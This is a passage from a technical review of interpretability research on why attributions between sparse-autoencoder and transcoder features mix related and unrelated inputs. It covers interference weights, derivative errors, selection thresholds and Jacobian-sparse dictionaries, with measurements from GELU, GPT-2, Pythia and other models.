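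In GELU-2L, the researchers studied a feature for the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in {'name': 'John'}. The ten tokens with the highest direct scores were all uninterpretable, and the quotation mark itself ranked 159th. To test individual tokens, they used path patching, changing only the input to the second MLP layer. The table lists the unexpected tokens they tested for these three features.

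| Output feature | Unexpected token | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (' | ह | Prompt containing the token | Fires, but less than on (' |
| (' | "Illustration", through attention | Several prompts | No apparent effect |
| "it is" | "stitial", through attention | Replace "then" in "then it is" | Rises from 1.390 to 1.521 |
| "it is" | "undes", through attention | Replace "then" in "then it is" | Rises from 1.390 to 1.626 |
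| Dictionary value | "corro" | Path patching | Rises by 0.108 |
| Dictionary value | "VERY" | Path patching in small steps | Rises at first, then falls |
| Dictionary value | Î, through attention | Place before the quotation mark | Doesn't fire |
| Dictionary value | A string of brackets and asterisks, through attention | Place before the quotation mark | 1.038, compared with 4.535 for the usual text |
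| Dictionary value | "perhaps", through attention and the first MLP layer | Use in a prompt with the quotation mark | 0.787 |

Six of the nine tokens had the predicted kind of effect. The derivative seems to have been wrong about the other three, although "Illustration" might have the predicted effect in an untested context. For "VERY", the derivative correctly predicted the effect of a small step towards that token's embedding, but not the effect of the full replacement.

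The researchers didn't measure the loss or train a second SAE for the six real effects, so these could be due to interference, a dictionary artefact or unrecognised structure. Interference seems most likely for "stitial" and "undes", since it is hard to see why either should come before "it is". Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a similar test to clean up feature descriptions automatically, keeping only candidate tokens that activate the feature when the model reads them. Their filter would remove Î but keep ह.

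The feature for 't, the ending of "don't" and "doesn't", had a different problem. Its de-embedding looked sensible, with 't first, followed by misspellings such as "didnt". Attention seemed to contribute little. On one example, all tokens except the marker at the start of the text added only 0.34 through attention. But replacing attention's output with its output from a prompt where the feature was off (resample ablation) changed the feature's activation by 1.12.

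They suggest that the derivative missed nonlinear effects in the MLP layer, which would make this a derivative error. But the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because the attribution estimates the effect of removing attention's contribution and leaves out the start marker, while the replacement may itself push the feature down. Multiplying n by the difference between the two attention outputs would give a fairer comparison.

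For the remaining GELU-1L feature, which fires on "is" in texts about theology and politics, attribution gave a readable mechanism. The direct path gave forms of the verb "to be", and one attention head gave tokens such as "soul", "mythology" and "Divine". Someone who had labelled the feature only "the word is" would have called the head's tokens unrelated and missed structure that the feature's top activating examples had already revealed.

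### Dense connections between two layers

The researchers also traced the GELU-2L SAE feature to the features of an earlier layer. The top input feature fired on nearly the same examples as the output feature, where a quotation mark follows a colon, but its activation was often high where the output feature's was low, and vice versa. Another high-scoring feature fired on `="`, which introduces a value in other kinds of code, so it is plausibly related. A third fired on a token that displayed only as gibberish. These results are mixed, but the scores are weights and don't account for which features are active on the text.

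The researchers had hoped for a few large weights, but 512 of the 16,384 input features scored more than two standard deviations from the mean, so they concluded that the connections are dense. The count alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a normal distribution about 745 of 16,384 values lie that far from the mean in either direction, and about 373 lie that far above it. So 512 is roughly what one would expect if no small group of features stood out, and it doesn't show that all 512 matter.

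The researchers also tested whether these weights predict real effects by adding each earlier feature's decoder direction to the second MLP layer's input and measuring the change in the output feature. On a prompt that strongly activated the output feature, the changes closely matched the derivative's predictions, so derivative error probably doesn't explain most of the density on that prompt. Either the model's connections between these features really are dense, through interference or shared roles, or the SAEs divide the computation badly. Dunefsky and colleagues later cited intractably large circuits through MLP layers as a reason to use transcoders instead of SAEs.

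### Where the linear approximation holds

If an MLP layer were linear, n would be the same on every text. The researchers took n for the 't feature from a text where the feature fired strongly and added it to the MLP layer's input on prompts of the form "The quick brown fox …". They also calculated n for each prompt and compared it with n for "The quick brown fox doesn't".

LayerNorm normalises the residual stream before each MLP layer. For this comparison, they either froze it, as in attribution graphs, or differentiated through it.

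| Last word | Preactivation before | After adding n | Rise | Similarity of n, LayerNorm frozen | Similarity of n, LayerNorm differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The rise more than doubles from "testing" to "dont", whereas a linear layer would give the same rise in every row. The derivative is most consistent on words that activate the feature.

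The GELU-2L feature showed the same pattern on 48 texts. Gradients from the 24 texts with the highest preactivations had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with one another. The average was 0.31 among the other 24 texts and 0.11 between the two groups. When the researchers repeated the test of adding decoder directions on a prompt that didn't activate the feature, the derivative's predictions were poor.

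Scaling up the input to LayerNorm doesn't change its output, so the gradient through it has no component along the current residual-stream vector. In a small model, one token's embedding can make up much of that vector, so the gradient may miss the direction that activates the feature.

The researchers also compared attributions for whole components, such as attention, with the effect of setting each component's output to zero. For each feature, they used its 200 most activating texts and 200 spread across its range. The two measures were correlated, more strongly on the top texts. Attributions for the 't feature agreed well with this test when the researchers differentiated through LayerNorm. The earlier conflict over attention may therefore be partly due to using a replacement instead of zero.

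For the "it is" feature, freezing LayerNorm gave the more readable list of tokens, with "is" at the top. Differentiating through LayerNorm filled the list with apparently unrelated tokens, but the component scores matched ablation only with this method. Although the token lists and component scores measure different things, a readable attribution was not a reliable sign of an accurate one.

### Gradient-based graphs in GPT-2 small

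A later project tried to explain the predictions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, by linking SAE features from every part of the network. It scored each feature by gradient times input, using the gradient of the loss. It kept the highest-scoring features in each part of each layer and calculated the edges between them, correcting for double-counted effects. It judged the graph by whether it explained the next token to a reader.

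The project examined the single highest-scoring final feature for each of five prompts and labelled it by the tokens it promoted on that prompt.

| Prompt | Model's top token | Tokens that the final feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames that follow "Michael" |
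| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

By the project's count, only the features for the closing bracket and "question" matched the prediction. This standard is strict, since it would not count a feature that promotes surnames after "Michael", even though that feature explains part of the prediction of "Jordan".

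The connections into the two matching features were less informative. For each one, the project listed the strongest earlier feature in each of three parts of the network. In both lists, two of the three features had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features appeared in both lists, although a closing bracket and the word "question" have little in common.

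Interference could produce this pattern, and so could large activations, which give features high gradient-times-input scores for many outputs. The features might also compute something general that both predictions need. The project didn't ablate these upstream features, so derivative error is also possible, and it's unclear which explanation applies to these examples.

The project concluded that local approximations built on ordinary SAEs can't be combined into a full explanation. It suggested the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues as a more promising approach, but didn't test them on these prompts. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* sets up a more direct test by training such transcoders on GPT-2 small for a task whose circuit is well understood.

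### Excitation and inhibition in a vision network

Negative attributions can be as confusing as positive ones. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) examines how an image classifier keeps a feature from firing on the wrong images. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues calculated gradient times input for the units of the preceding layer, then separately summed the positive scores (E⁺) and the magnitudes of the negative scores (E⁻). If both totals are large, inhibition may be cancelling excitation.

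A function called exclusive or (XOR) needs this kind of cancellation. Its output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on:

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

When both inputs are on, the first neuron contributes 2 and the second −2, so E⁺ and E⁻ are both 2 and the output is correctly zero. Without the second neuron, the output would be 2.

Hamblin and colleagues then showed that superposition produces the same pattern without any such function. They trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, two for each input, each input contributed only to its own output. With 10, 8 or 6 neurons, inputs also had positive and negative attributions to outputs that should not depend on them. The outputs remained accurate because excitation exceeded inhibition only for the correct pairs. XOR networks with too few neurons showed similar attributions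 between unrelated inputs and outputs.

In the absolute-value networks, we know these attributions are interference because we know the correct function. Ablating one neuron at a time would not reveal this. Suppose an unrelated input switches on two neurons that contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to an output. Removing the negative contribution would raise the output to 0.5 and increase the loss. Removing the second XOR neuron would also increase the loss. The negative weight is useful, but only because it cancels interference. Varying the inputs distinguishes the two cases, because turning on just one XOR input activates the output, while the unrelated input never does.

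The same ambiguity appeared in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on photographs. One of its units responds to curves at a particular angle. On some images, a curve at that angle excited the unit while a different curve elsewhere inhibited it, which is easy to understand. On others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place in the image, and these cases could be either functional inhibition or interference.

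Hamblin and colleagues looked for interference across the network by selecting the images with the largest total attribution for each of 20 random units per layer. In deeper layers, units increasingly shared these images, although the images that activated each unit most remained almost entirely different. The researchers had predicted this sharing from superposition, because interference should affect many features at once. But an image that strongly activates many units in the preceding layer could also produce large attributions across the layer, so the result supports interference but doesn't prove it for any particular image.

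### Other published examples

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a transcoder feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights to the model's output promote tokens in Arabic script, and these connections are interference according to the loss measurements. However, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promote parts of Chinese characters, and these weights reduce the loss.

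A feature for new lines in code does not quite fit any of the four explanations. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, such as being the 500th token in the text, rather than from the newline token. Its strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens, although it fires weakly on some of them. Token positions also affect the feature through attention, and this effect nearly cancels the direct one, leaving a roughly constant amount. The position weights look important only because they include the direct effect and omit the one through attention.

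The negative weights turned out to be unrecognised structure. Code that comes before a new line or a space sends similar input to the feature through attention. The negative weight from whitespace raises the amount of input the feature needs to fire, so it fires mainly on new lines.

Lindsey and colleagues had similar difficulties when they replaced an MLP layer with many linear maps, only a few of which are active at once. They trained SAEs before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that interacted most strongly through each map. They found these pairs hard to interpret and presumed that interference was the cause, but they reported neither a count of the pairs nor any ablation results for them.

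None of these studies reports how common mixed attribution is. The nine tokens in the GELU table can't provide an estimate either, because the researchers chose which surprising tokens to test and didn't check a random sample of connections.

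## Measurements across a trained model's connections

Case studies show that some surprising connections are interference, but not how common such interference is. To find out, researchers have measured large samples of connections in trained models without selecting for surprising ones.

### Weighting connections by activity

Ameisen and colleagues looked for connection strengths that would hold on every text, not just one prompt. They started from the virtual weights between the features of a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j is the dot product of j's encoder direction with the sum of the decoder directions that i writes before j reads.

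Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has a non-zero virtual weight, even if the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often connected features were active together in an 18-layer research model, using about 150 million tokens. They sampled 1,000 features from those that appeared in their graphs for addition problems. Among the smallest weights, often fewer than 10% connected features that were ever active together. A significant share of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile also connected features that were never active together. Ameisen and colleagues say this suggests interference but does not prove it, because rarer text might use these connections.

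They corrected for unused connections by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of joint activity. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here E is the average over all tokens. The fraction is the source feature's average activation on tokens where the target is active, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. The table shows invented examples in which the source has an activation of 10 whenever it is active.

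| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source's average activation where the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on 1% of the target's tokens | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Active on all of the target's tokens | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Active on every token in the data | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Always switches the target off | −1 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly discards the first connection but also discards the last, which is real inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The fourth source shows another weakness, which is that a feature that is always active gets a high score for any target to which it has a moderate weight. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA depends on the dataset, making it a less reliable description of the weights. TWERA also measures only whether the model uses a connection, and a connection it uses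 can still be interference.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the features to a narrow domain. They ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten prompts. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5.

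This didn't require changing any weights, so the readable connections were already there, mixed in with weights to features that play no part in addition. But addition features are unusually easy to label, because the researchers could plot each feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they thought a "6 + 9" feature responded to sums ending in 5. Outside such domains, they found most global connections hard to understand, partly because these virtual weights leave out paths through attention.

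### A one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studied which connections improve a model's predictions, using a transformer small enough to measure directly. The transformer has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code, then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP layer.

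The matrices along each route through the model were multiplied together. Each input is a token or a position in the text, for a total of 5,120 inputs. Each attention head has its own set of weights for the routes that pass through it.

| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to output token, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to output token, through attention | 83.9 |
| Feature to output token | 16.8 |
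| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs that determine where a head attends | 104.9 |

There are about 331 million weights in total, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. Because the model has no normalisation, these weights and a correction for the transcoder's error reproduce the model's output exactly. The weights between inputs and output tokens, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", don't involve any learned dictionary, so interference among them can't be a dictionary artefact.

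### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The study measures each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change if the weight were zero. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p,

effectiveness = ½ × average of w²s²p(1 − p)

The average is over about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is very unlikely. For example, with a source activation of 1, a weight of 2 onto a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 onto a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is 10,000 times larger.

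For weights into transcoder features, the study recalculates the feature's activation without the weight, applying the threshold again, and then estimates the effect on the output. This avoids the derivative errors described earlier for inactive and barely active units.

Helpfulness applies the loss test from the toy model of interference weights. It is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight into an output token, removal changes the loss at each position by

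log(1 − p(1 − e^(−ws))) + c × ws

where c is 1 if that token is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. When ws is small, this formula gives a simple relation between the two measures:

helpfulness ≈ effectiveness + average of ws(c − p)

The last term is zero if the model predicts the token as often as it occurs when the source is active. The weight's helpfulness then equals its effectiveness, so the weight can't be harmful. For "utions" after "IN", c is always 0, and a positive weight only raises the probability of a wrong answer.

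The same term explains how a harmful weight can remain after training. The term equals −w times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If every virtual weight were a separate parameter, training would drive this slope to zero. But the 331 million virtual weights are products of only 2.9 million parameters, so training can't adjust them independently.

### Why the largest weights can mislead

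In one of the study's examples, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". None of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first: the top output is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly, so looking only at each path's top output would not explain the prediction.

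The direct weights from "IN" became readable when the researchers sorted them by effectiveness instead of size. "utions" moved down the list because it had only about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the top weights. "E" rose to second place, behind "T", and the other top tokens were also capitalised continuations that could plausibly follow "IN". Sorting worked less well on the French word-ending feature. It moved the Arabic-script tokens down the list but left harmful weights mixed with helpful ones.

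The study's first main finding is that helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, about 40% had a negative one and the rest had no effect. If size and helpfulness were unrelated, about half of the largest weights into an output would be harmful or have no effect, and a list of them would look like mixed attribution even if every label were correct. This doesn't always happen, since the largest weights for the Chinese text feature are helpful.

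However, the model's loss was still falling when training ended. Results from the toy model suggest that the sizes of helpful and harmful weights might overlap less with longer training.

Effectiveness is a better guide than size, but mainly for the most effective weights. The researchers measured 1,111 weights spread across the range of effectiveness. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss.

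### Removing interference from the whole model

If interference were hiding a simple mechanism, removing the interference should leave a small set of readable connections. The study tested this by deleting weights, starting with the least effective. Before deletion, the loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms).

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
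|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. The second main finding is therefore that most virtual weights barely matter. But removing 85% of them still left about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Removing 99% brought the number down to about the original model's parameter count but severely damaged the model's predictions.

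A better way of ranking the weights probably wouldn't solve this, because a large number of them are helpful, which is the third main finding. Tens of percent of the weights have a helpfulness clearly above zero. Some of these matter very little, so the researchers also asked how many weights hold most of the total helpfulness. Ignoring interactions between weights, they estimate that 90% of it lies in 2.4% of the weights (about 8 million) and 99% in 13.6% (about 45 million).

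Arora and colleagues ranked the weights in the toy model of interference weights with their Matryoshka method, then removed the lowest-ranked ones together. The network's loss fell below that of the intact network, which confirms that the interference weights increase the loss as a group. Other methods ranked the same weights poorly, so a poor result from one ranking doesn't prove that no small circuit exists.

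In the one-layer language model, filtering revealed readable structure around some individual tokens and features, such as "IN", but didn't produce a readable account of the whole model. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for this. For example, if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, one rule about a group could replace thousands of separate weights. The remaining density would then be unrecognised structure, but they haven't found such a description. Their transcoder also has several features that respond to unrelated things, which may explain some of the density.

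Other researchers have tried to find better units by splitting a model's parameters into components, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that one such method recovers the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some with superposition. The review leaves open whether such methods can separate interference from intended connections in real models. The method assumes that a model's weights are a sum of its mechanisms. Olah and colleagues question this assumption, and their example of two features that share one doubling circuit shows how it could fail.

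A small, readable circuit may also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates work on transformers trained with mostly zero weights, and presents evidence that the circuits pruned from these models don't match how the models compute. Low loss and a short list of connections are therefore not enough to show that pruning has found a hidden mechanism.

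### Connections near the selection threshold

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, and in a TopK SAE a tiny change in a preactivation can turn a feature on or off. Li measured how often this matters in five public pairs of SAEs for Pythia, a family of small language models. Each SAE has 32,768 features and keeps the 16 or 32 with the highest preactivations at each token. Li changed every active feature in the earlier SAE at 512 positions and recorded the effect on the later one.

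Reducing a feature's activation by only 10% changed the later selection in 19% to 25% of cases. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its preactivation must move for the feature to enter or leave the selection. The unselected feature closest to the cut-off usually had a very small margin.

For one model and pair of layers, Li could compare TopK SAEs with SAEs that use a ReLU, where a feature's activation changes continuously from zero. The table gives the median error in the predicted change in activations, as a share of the true change. The standard prediction keeps the original set of active features fixed. The corrected prediction adds the predicted changes and then applies the TopK or ReLU rule again.

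| SAE rule | Standard prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The layer between the SAEs is the same in both rows, which supports the earlier conclusion that most of the TopK error comes from the selection rule. However, the SAEs differ in other ways, including their training. The correction is less useful when many features change at once. When Li removed all 16 active features on one pair, the corrected prediction had an error of 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the standard one.

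On the subject–verb agreement task, the corrected prediction of the model's output was off by 0.285 logits on average, and the standard prediction by 0.146. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. The features that entered the selection accounted for only 8% of the change in the output. Many of the jumps near the threshold are therefore large in the graph but have little effect on the model's output.

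The threshold also affects comparisons between dictionaries, which help identify dictionary artefacts. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds and tried to reconstruct the connections found with one SAE from those found with another. Matching each feature to at most one counterpart recovered only 22% of the full graph's squared size, while allowing combinations of a few features recovered 57%. Only about 20% of the feature directions had a single counterpart that fitted well enough. Two dictionaries can therefore describe many of the same connections without having the same features.

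Much of the apparent disagreement came from features just below the cut-off. For connections between the first SAE's active features, the reconstruction recovered 85% when it could use every feature in the second SAE, but 47% when it could use only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off reversed 73% of that drop, while adding back a random tenth reversed 11%. A connection that disappears under a different SAE may still be present just below the cut-off, so its disappearance alone doesn't show that it was an artefact.

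### Features that predict an output without affecting it

A reader usually judges two features to be related because they are active on similar text. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well such associations predict what a feature does. They studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They used the log-probability of the correct answer as the output.

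In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on associations ranked one feature first, but ablating that feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. A gradient computed with one backward pass closely predicted both results.

They also fitted linear probes, here regressions that predict the output from a feature's activity at the final token. The probe's coefficient estimates the effect of changing the feature. They compared this estimate with attribution, the average derivative of the output along the feature's decoder direction, and ablated individual features to check whether each method had correctly predicted the sign of the effect.

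| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe did poorly on signs partly because it read only the final token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the features had a noticeable attribution, but the probe gave them an expected effect of almost zero. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the final token, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign.

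Correlated activations cause a different error. Suppose two activations are always equal but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly and has a coefficient of 1. But changing the first activation has no effect on the output, so its attribution is correctly zero. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that activations and outputs on ordinary text can't determine the effect of changing activations in a direction in which they never vary on that text. The gradient provides the missing information because it is computed from the model itself.

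The gradient was accurate only for changes that were not too large. When the researchers moved activations slightly along a feature's direction, the median ratio of the actual effect to the attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. At a distance based on the feature's highest observed activation, the attribution nearly always had the correct sign. At five times that distance, it was usually wrong by more than half. These tests covered only one layer of each model and measured effects on the final answer, so accuracy could differ for connections between features.

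Attribution was also better for choosing which feature to change, though far from perfect. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of ranking features in 28 combinations of model and task. At the distance based on the highest activation, attribution ranked the feature with the largest effect first in 16 combinations, while the association-based score did so in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1.

Given these results, an input feature in a mixed attribution may affect the output even if its label is unrelated, and a feature with a related label may occur alongside the output without affecting it.

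## Training features for sparse or accurate Jacobians

Researchers can also train new features in a way that accounts for the connections between them. If a different set of features gives the same layer a sparse Jacobian, and the sparsity isn't an artifact of training, then the original features obscured a simpler structure.

Suppose a layer passes on two properties, French text and code, unchanged and each along its own direction. If the dictionaries on both sides of the layer have one feature for each property, the Jacobian is the identity matrix. Suppose instead that the input dictionary contains two mixtures, (French + code)/√2 and (French − code)/√2. Every entry of the Jacobian is then 0.71 or −0.71, and both output features seem to depend on both input features. The layer is the same in both cases, so an input dictionary with one feature for each property would remove the mixing.

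The same freedom can produce a sparse Jacobian where there is no structure. Any matrix J has a singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular and Σ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. If the columns of V serve as input features and the columns of U as output features, each output depends on at most one input, even in a layer with random weights. A sparse Jacobian is therefore informative only if the features meet some further requirement, such as describing each token's activations with a few active features.

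### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues impose both requirements at once. They train the two SAEs on an MLP layer's input x and output y together, and minimise

error(x) + error(y) + (λ/k²) × Σ |eᵢ · J dⱼ|

The first two terms are the SAEs' squared reconstruction errors. The sum covers every pair of an input feature j and an output feature i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs. Each SAE keeps only its k highest activations, usually 32, so at most k² terms in the sum are non-zero.

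The Jacobian is quick to compute because its active part is a product of three matrices. One connects the active input features to the neurons, one holds the slopes of the neurons' activation functions, and one connects the neurons to the active output features. On Pythia-70M, a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train and a single ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about 9% to the training time.

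Training could lower such a penalty without removing any connections. Halving the length of an input feature's decoder direction and doubling its activation would halve its Jacobian entries but change neither the reconstruction nor the attributions. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by resetting every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step.

### Sparsity gained and its cost

On one layer of Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. Most of this change came from increased sparsity, although the Jacobian also shrank slightly overall. Farnik and colleagues distinguished the two effects by comparing several norms of the Jacobian, some sensitive to many small entries and others to a few large ones.

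With the penalty weight λ at about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and about 1 for Pythia-70M, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties made the reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the output SAE, for unexplained reasons. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict where a feature is active from the feature's description, were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

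The strongest connections were generally interpretable. In one pair, both features respond to words such as "didn" just before "'t". In another, both respond to "non-", as in "non-standard". In the top example for that second pair, the Jacobian entry peaks at 0.253, the input feature's activation at 16.6 and the output feature's at 4.1. If the peaks fall on the same token, the attribution is 0.253 × 16.6 = 4.2, so this one input feature would account for roughly all of the output feature's activation.

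However, mixed attribution already includes one input of similar meaning, and these examples show only that such connections survive, not what happened to the dissimilar inputs. To find out, one could trace the same output property through both dictionaries and ablate the inputs that appear in only one of them.

### Predicting larger changes

A penalty on derivatives is useful only if the derivatives also predict the effects of larger changes. Farnik and colleagues tested this by subtracting 1 from an input feature's activation (the median is 2.5) and measuring the change in an active output feature. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the change was nearly the size the Jacobian entry predicted. They also classified 10,000 relationships between single input and output features over the normal range of activations. Of these, 88% were linear, 10% jumped at a threshold and were linear above it, and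 2% had some other shape.

An error rate of 2.3% still means about 0.7 wrong predictions each time one input feature changes, because each input feature has 32 active output features. Most of these errors occur when an output feature falls out of the SAE's top 32 and its activation drops to zero, which fits Li's finding that zeroing a single feature usually changes the selection. The test also misses features that would enter the top 32, because it covers only output features that were already active.

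The share of linear relationships was noticeably higher with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones. The penalty therefore selected features with more accurate derivatives, and derivative error probably explains few of the connections between them. But a connection that is linear on one token can have a different slope on another. In Pythia-410M, the Jacobian entries had an average size of 0.0019, and the entry for a given pair of features typically had a standard deviation of about 0.0009 across tokens.

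### Comparison with randomised models

To test whether the penalty alone produces the sparsity, Farnik and colleagues reset a transformer's weights to random values and trained both kinds of SAE on it. If it did, the penalty should work just as well on this model, which has learned nothing, as on the trained one. With either kind of SAE, the trained model's Jacobian was substantially sparser than the random model's. Switching from ordinary to Jacobian SAEs also increased sparsity much more for the trained model.

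The comparison with a random transformer is better evidence than the interpretability scores, because earlier work cited by Farnik and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs score about equally on interpretability for random and trained transformers. The smaller improvement on the random model gives a rough idea of how much sparsity the penalty can create by itself. But randomising the whole model also changes the activations that the SAEs have to describe, so randomising only the MLP layer would be a stricter control.

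Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sparse computation. Their method also covers only one MLP layer at a time, and they tested it on an older type of MLP than most recent language models use.

### SCALAR

A more direct test is to cut the weak connections and see whether the model still works. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) did this in a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. It ranked every connection between two SAEs by its integrated-gradients attribution, calculated over many samples. It then kept only the top n connections and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities had moved from the originals. The SCALAR score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against n. A low score means a few connections are enough to preserve the predictions.

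The total score of Jacobian SAEs over all four layers was 8.5% lower than that of ordinary TopK SAEs. Jacobian SAEs were 24.5% better in the second layer and 9.6% better in the third, but 14% worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, with a large uncertainty. Both scores there were tiny, and Fillingham and colleagues suspect that the penalty was poorly tuned.

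The 8.5% improvement is small compared with the reduction in large Jacobian entries on Pythia, but the models differ greatly in size, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The score also rises when the SAEs reconstruct activations poorly, which could hide some of the gain in sparsity. Still, the result suggests that removing large Jacobian entries doesn't proportionally reduce the number of connections needed for the predictions.

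Fillingham and colleagues also introduced Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE reuses the features of all earlier layers and adds some new ones. The aim is to have one feature represent a property that passes through the model unchanged, instead of a new set of related features at every layer. For these SAEs they report an absolute score and a relative score, which is the absolute score divided by the number of possible connections. The table compares Staircase SAEs with TopK SAEs across whole transformer layers. The middle column follows from the dictionary sizes.

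| Layer | Change in absolute score | Possible connections, relative to TopK | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7% | 2 times | −53% |
| 2 | +65% | 6 times | −73% |
| 3 | +107% | 12 times | −83% |
| 4 | +126% | 20 times | −89% |

In the last three layers, the relative score improves only because it is divided by a larger number. Fillingham and colleagues point out that adding features that never become active would also lower the relative score. The absolute score, however, can favour small dictionaries with dense connections. The absolute score matters more to someone who has to read the connections, and by that measure Staircase SAEs were 29% worse over the four layers. They did better across the feedforward blocks alone (the MLP layer with its normalisation and residual connection), where their absolute score was 19% lower.

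### The Local Interaction Basis

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the Local Interaction Basis, which describes each layer in new coordinates without using a large dictionary. The method drops directions that don't affect later computation and aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. In a network trained on modular addition and in an image classifier, the new coordinates interacted more sparsely than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. In language models, the method didn't substantially improve sparsity or interpretability.

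Superposition is one possible reason for the weak result. A set of coordinates can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, but a language model probably stores many more features than that.

The Jacobian also may not contain enough information to determine the features, which is a problem of identifiability. In the example of French and code, the Jacobian is the identity matrix when the correct features are used, but it is also the identity matrix when the same two mixtures are used as both the input and the output features. Sparsity therefore can't distinguish French and code from their mixtures. When the singular values all differ, the singular value decomposition does pick out one set of directions, but these are perpendicular by construction, unlike features in superposition.

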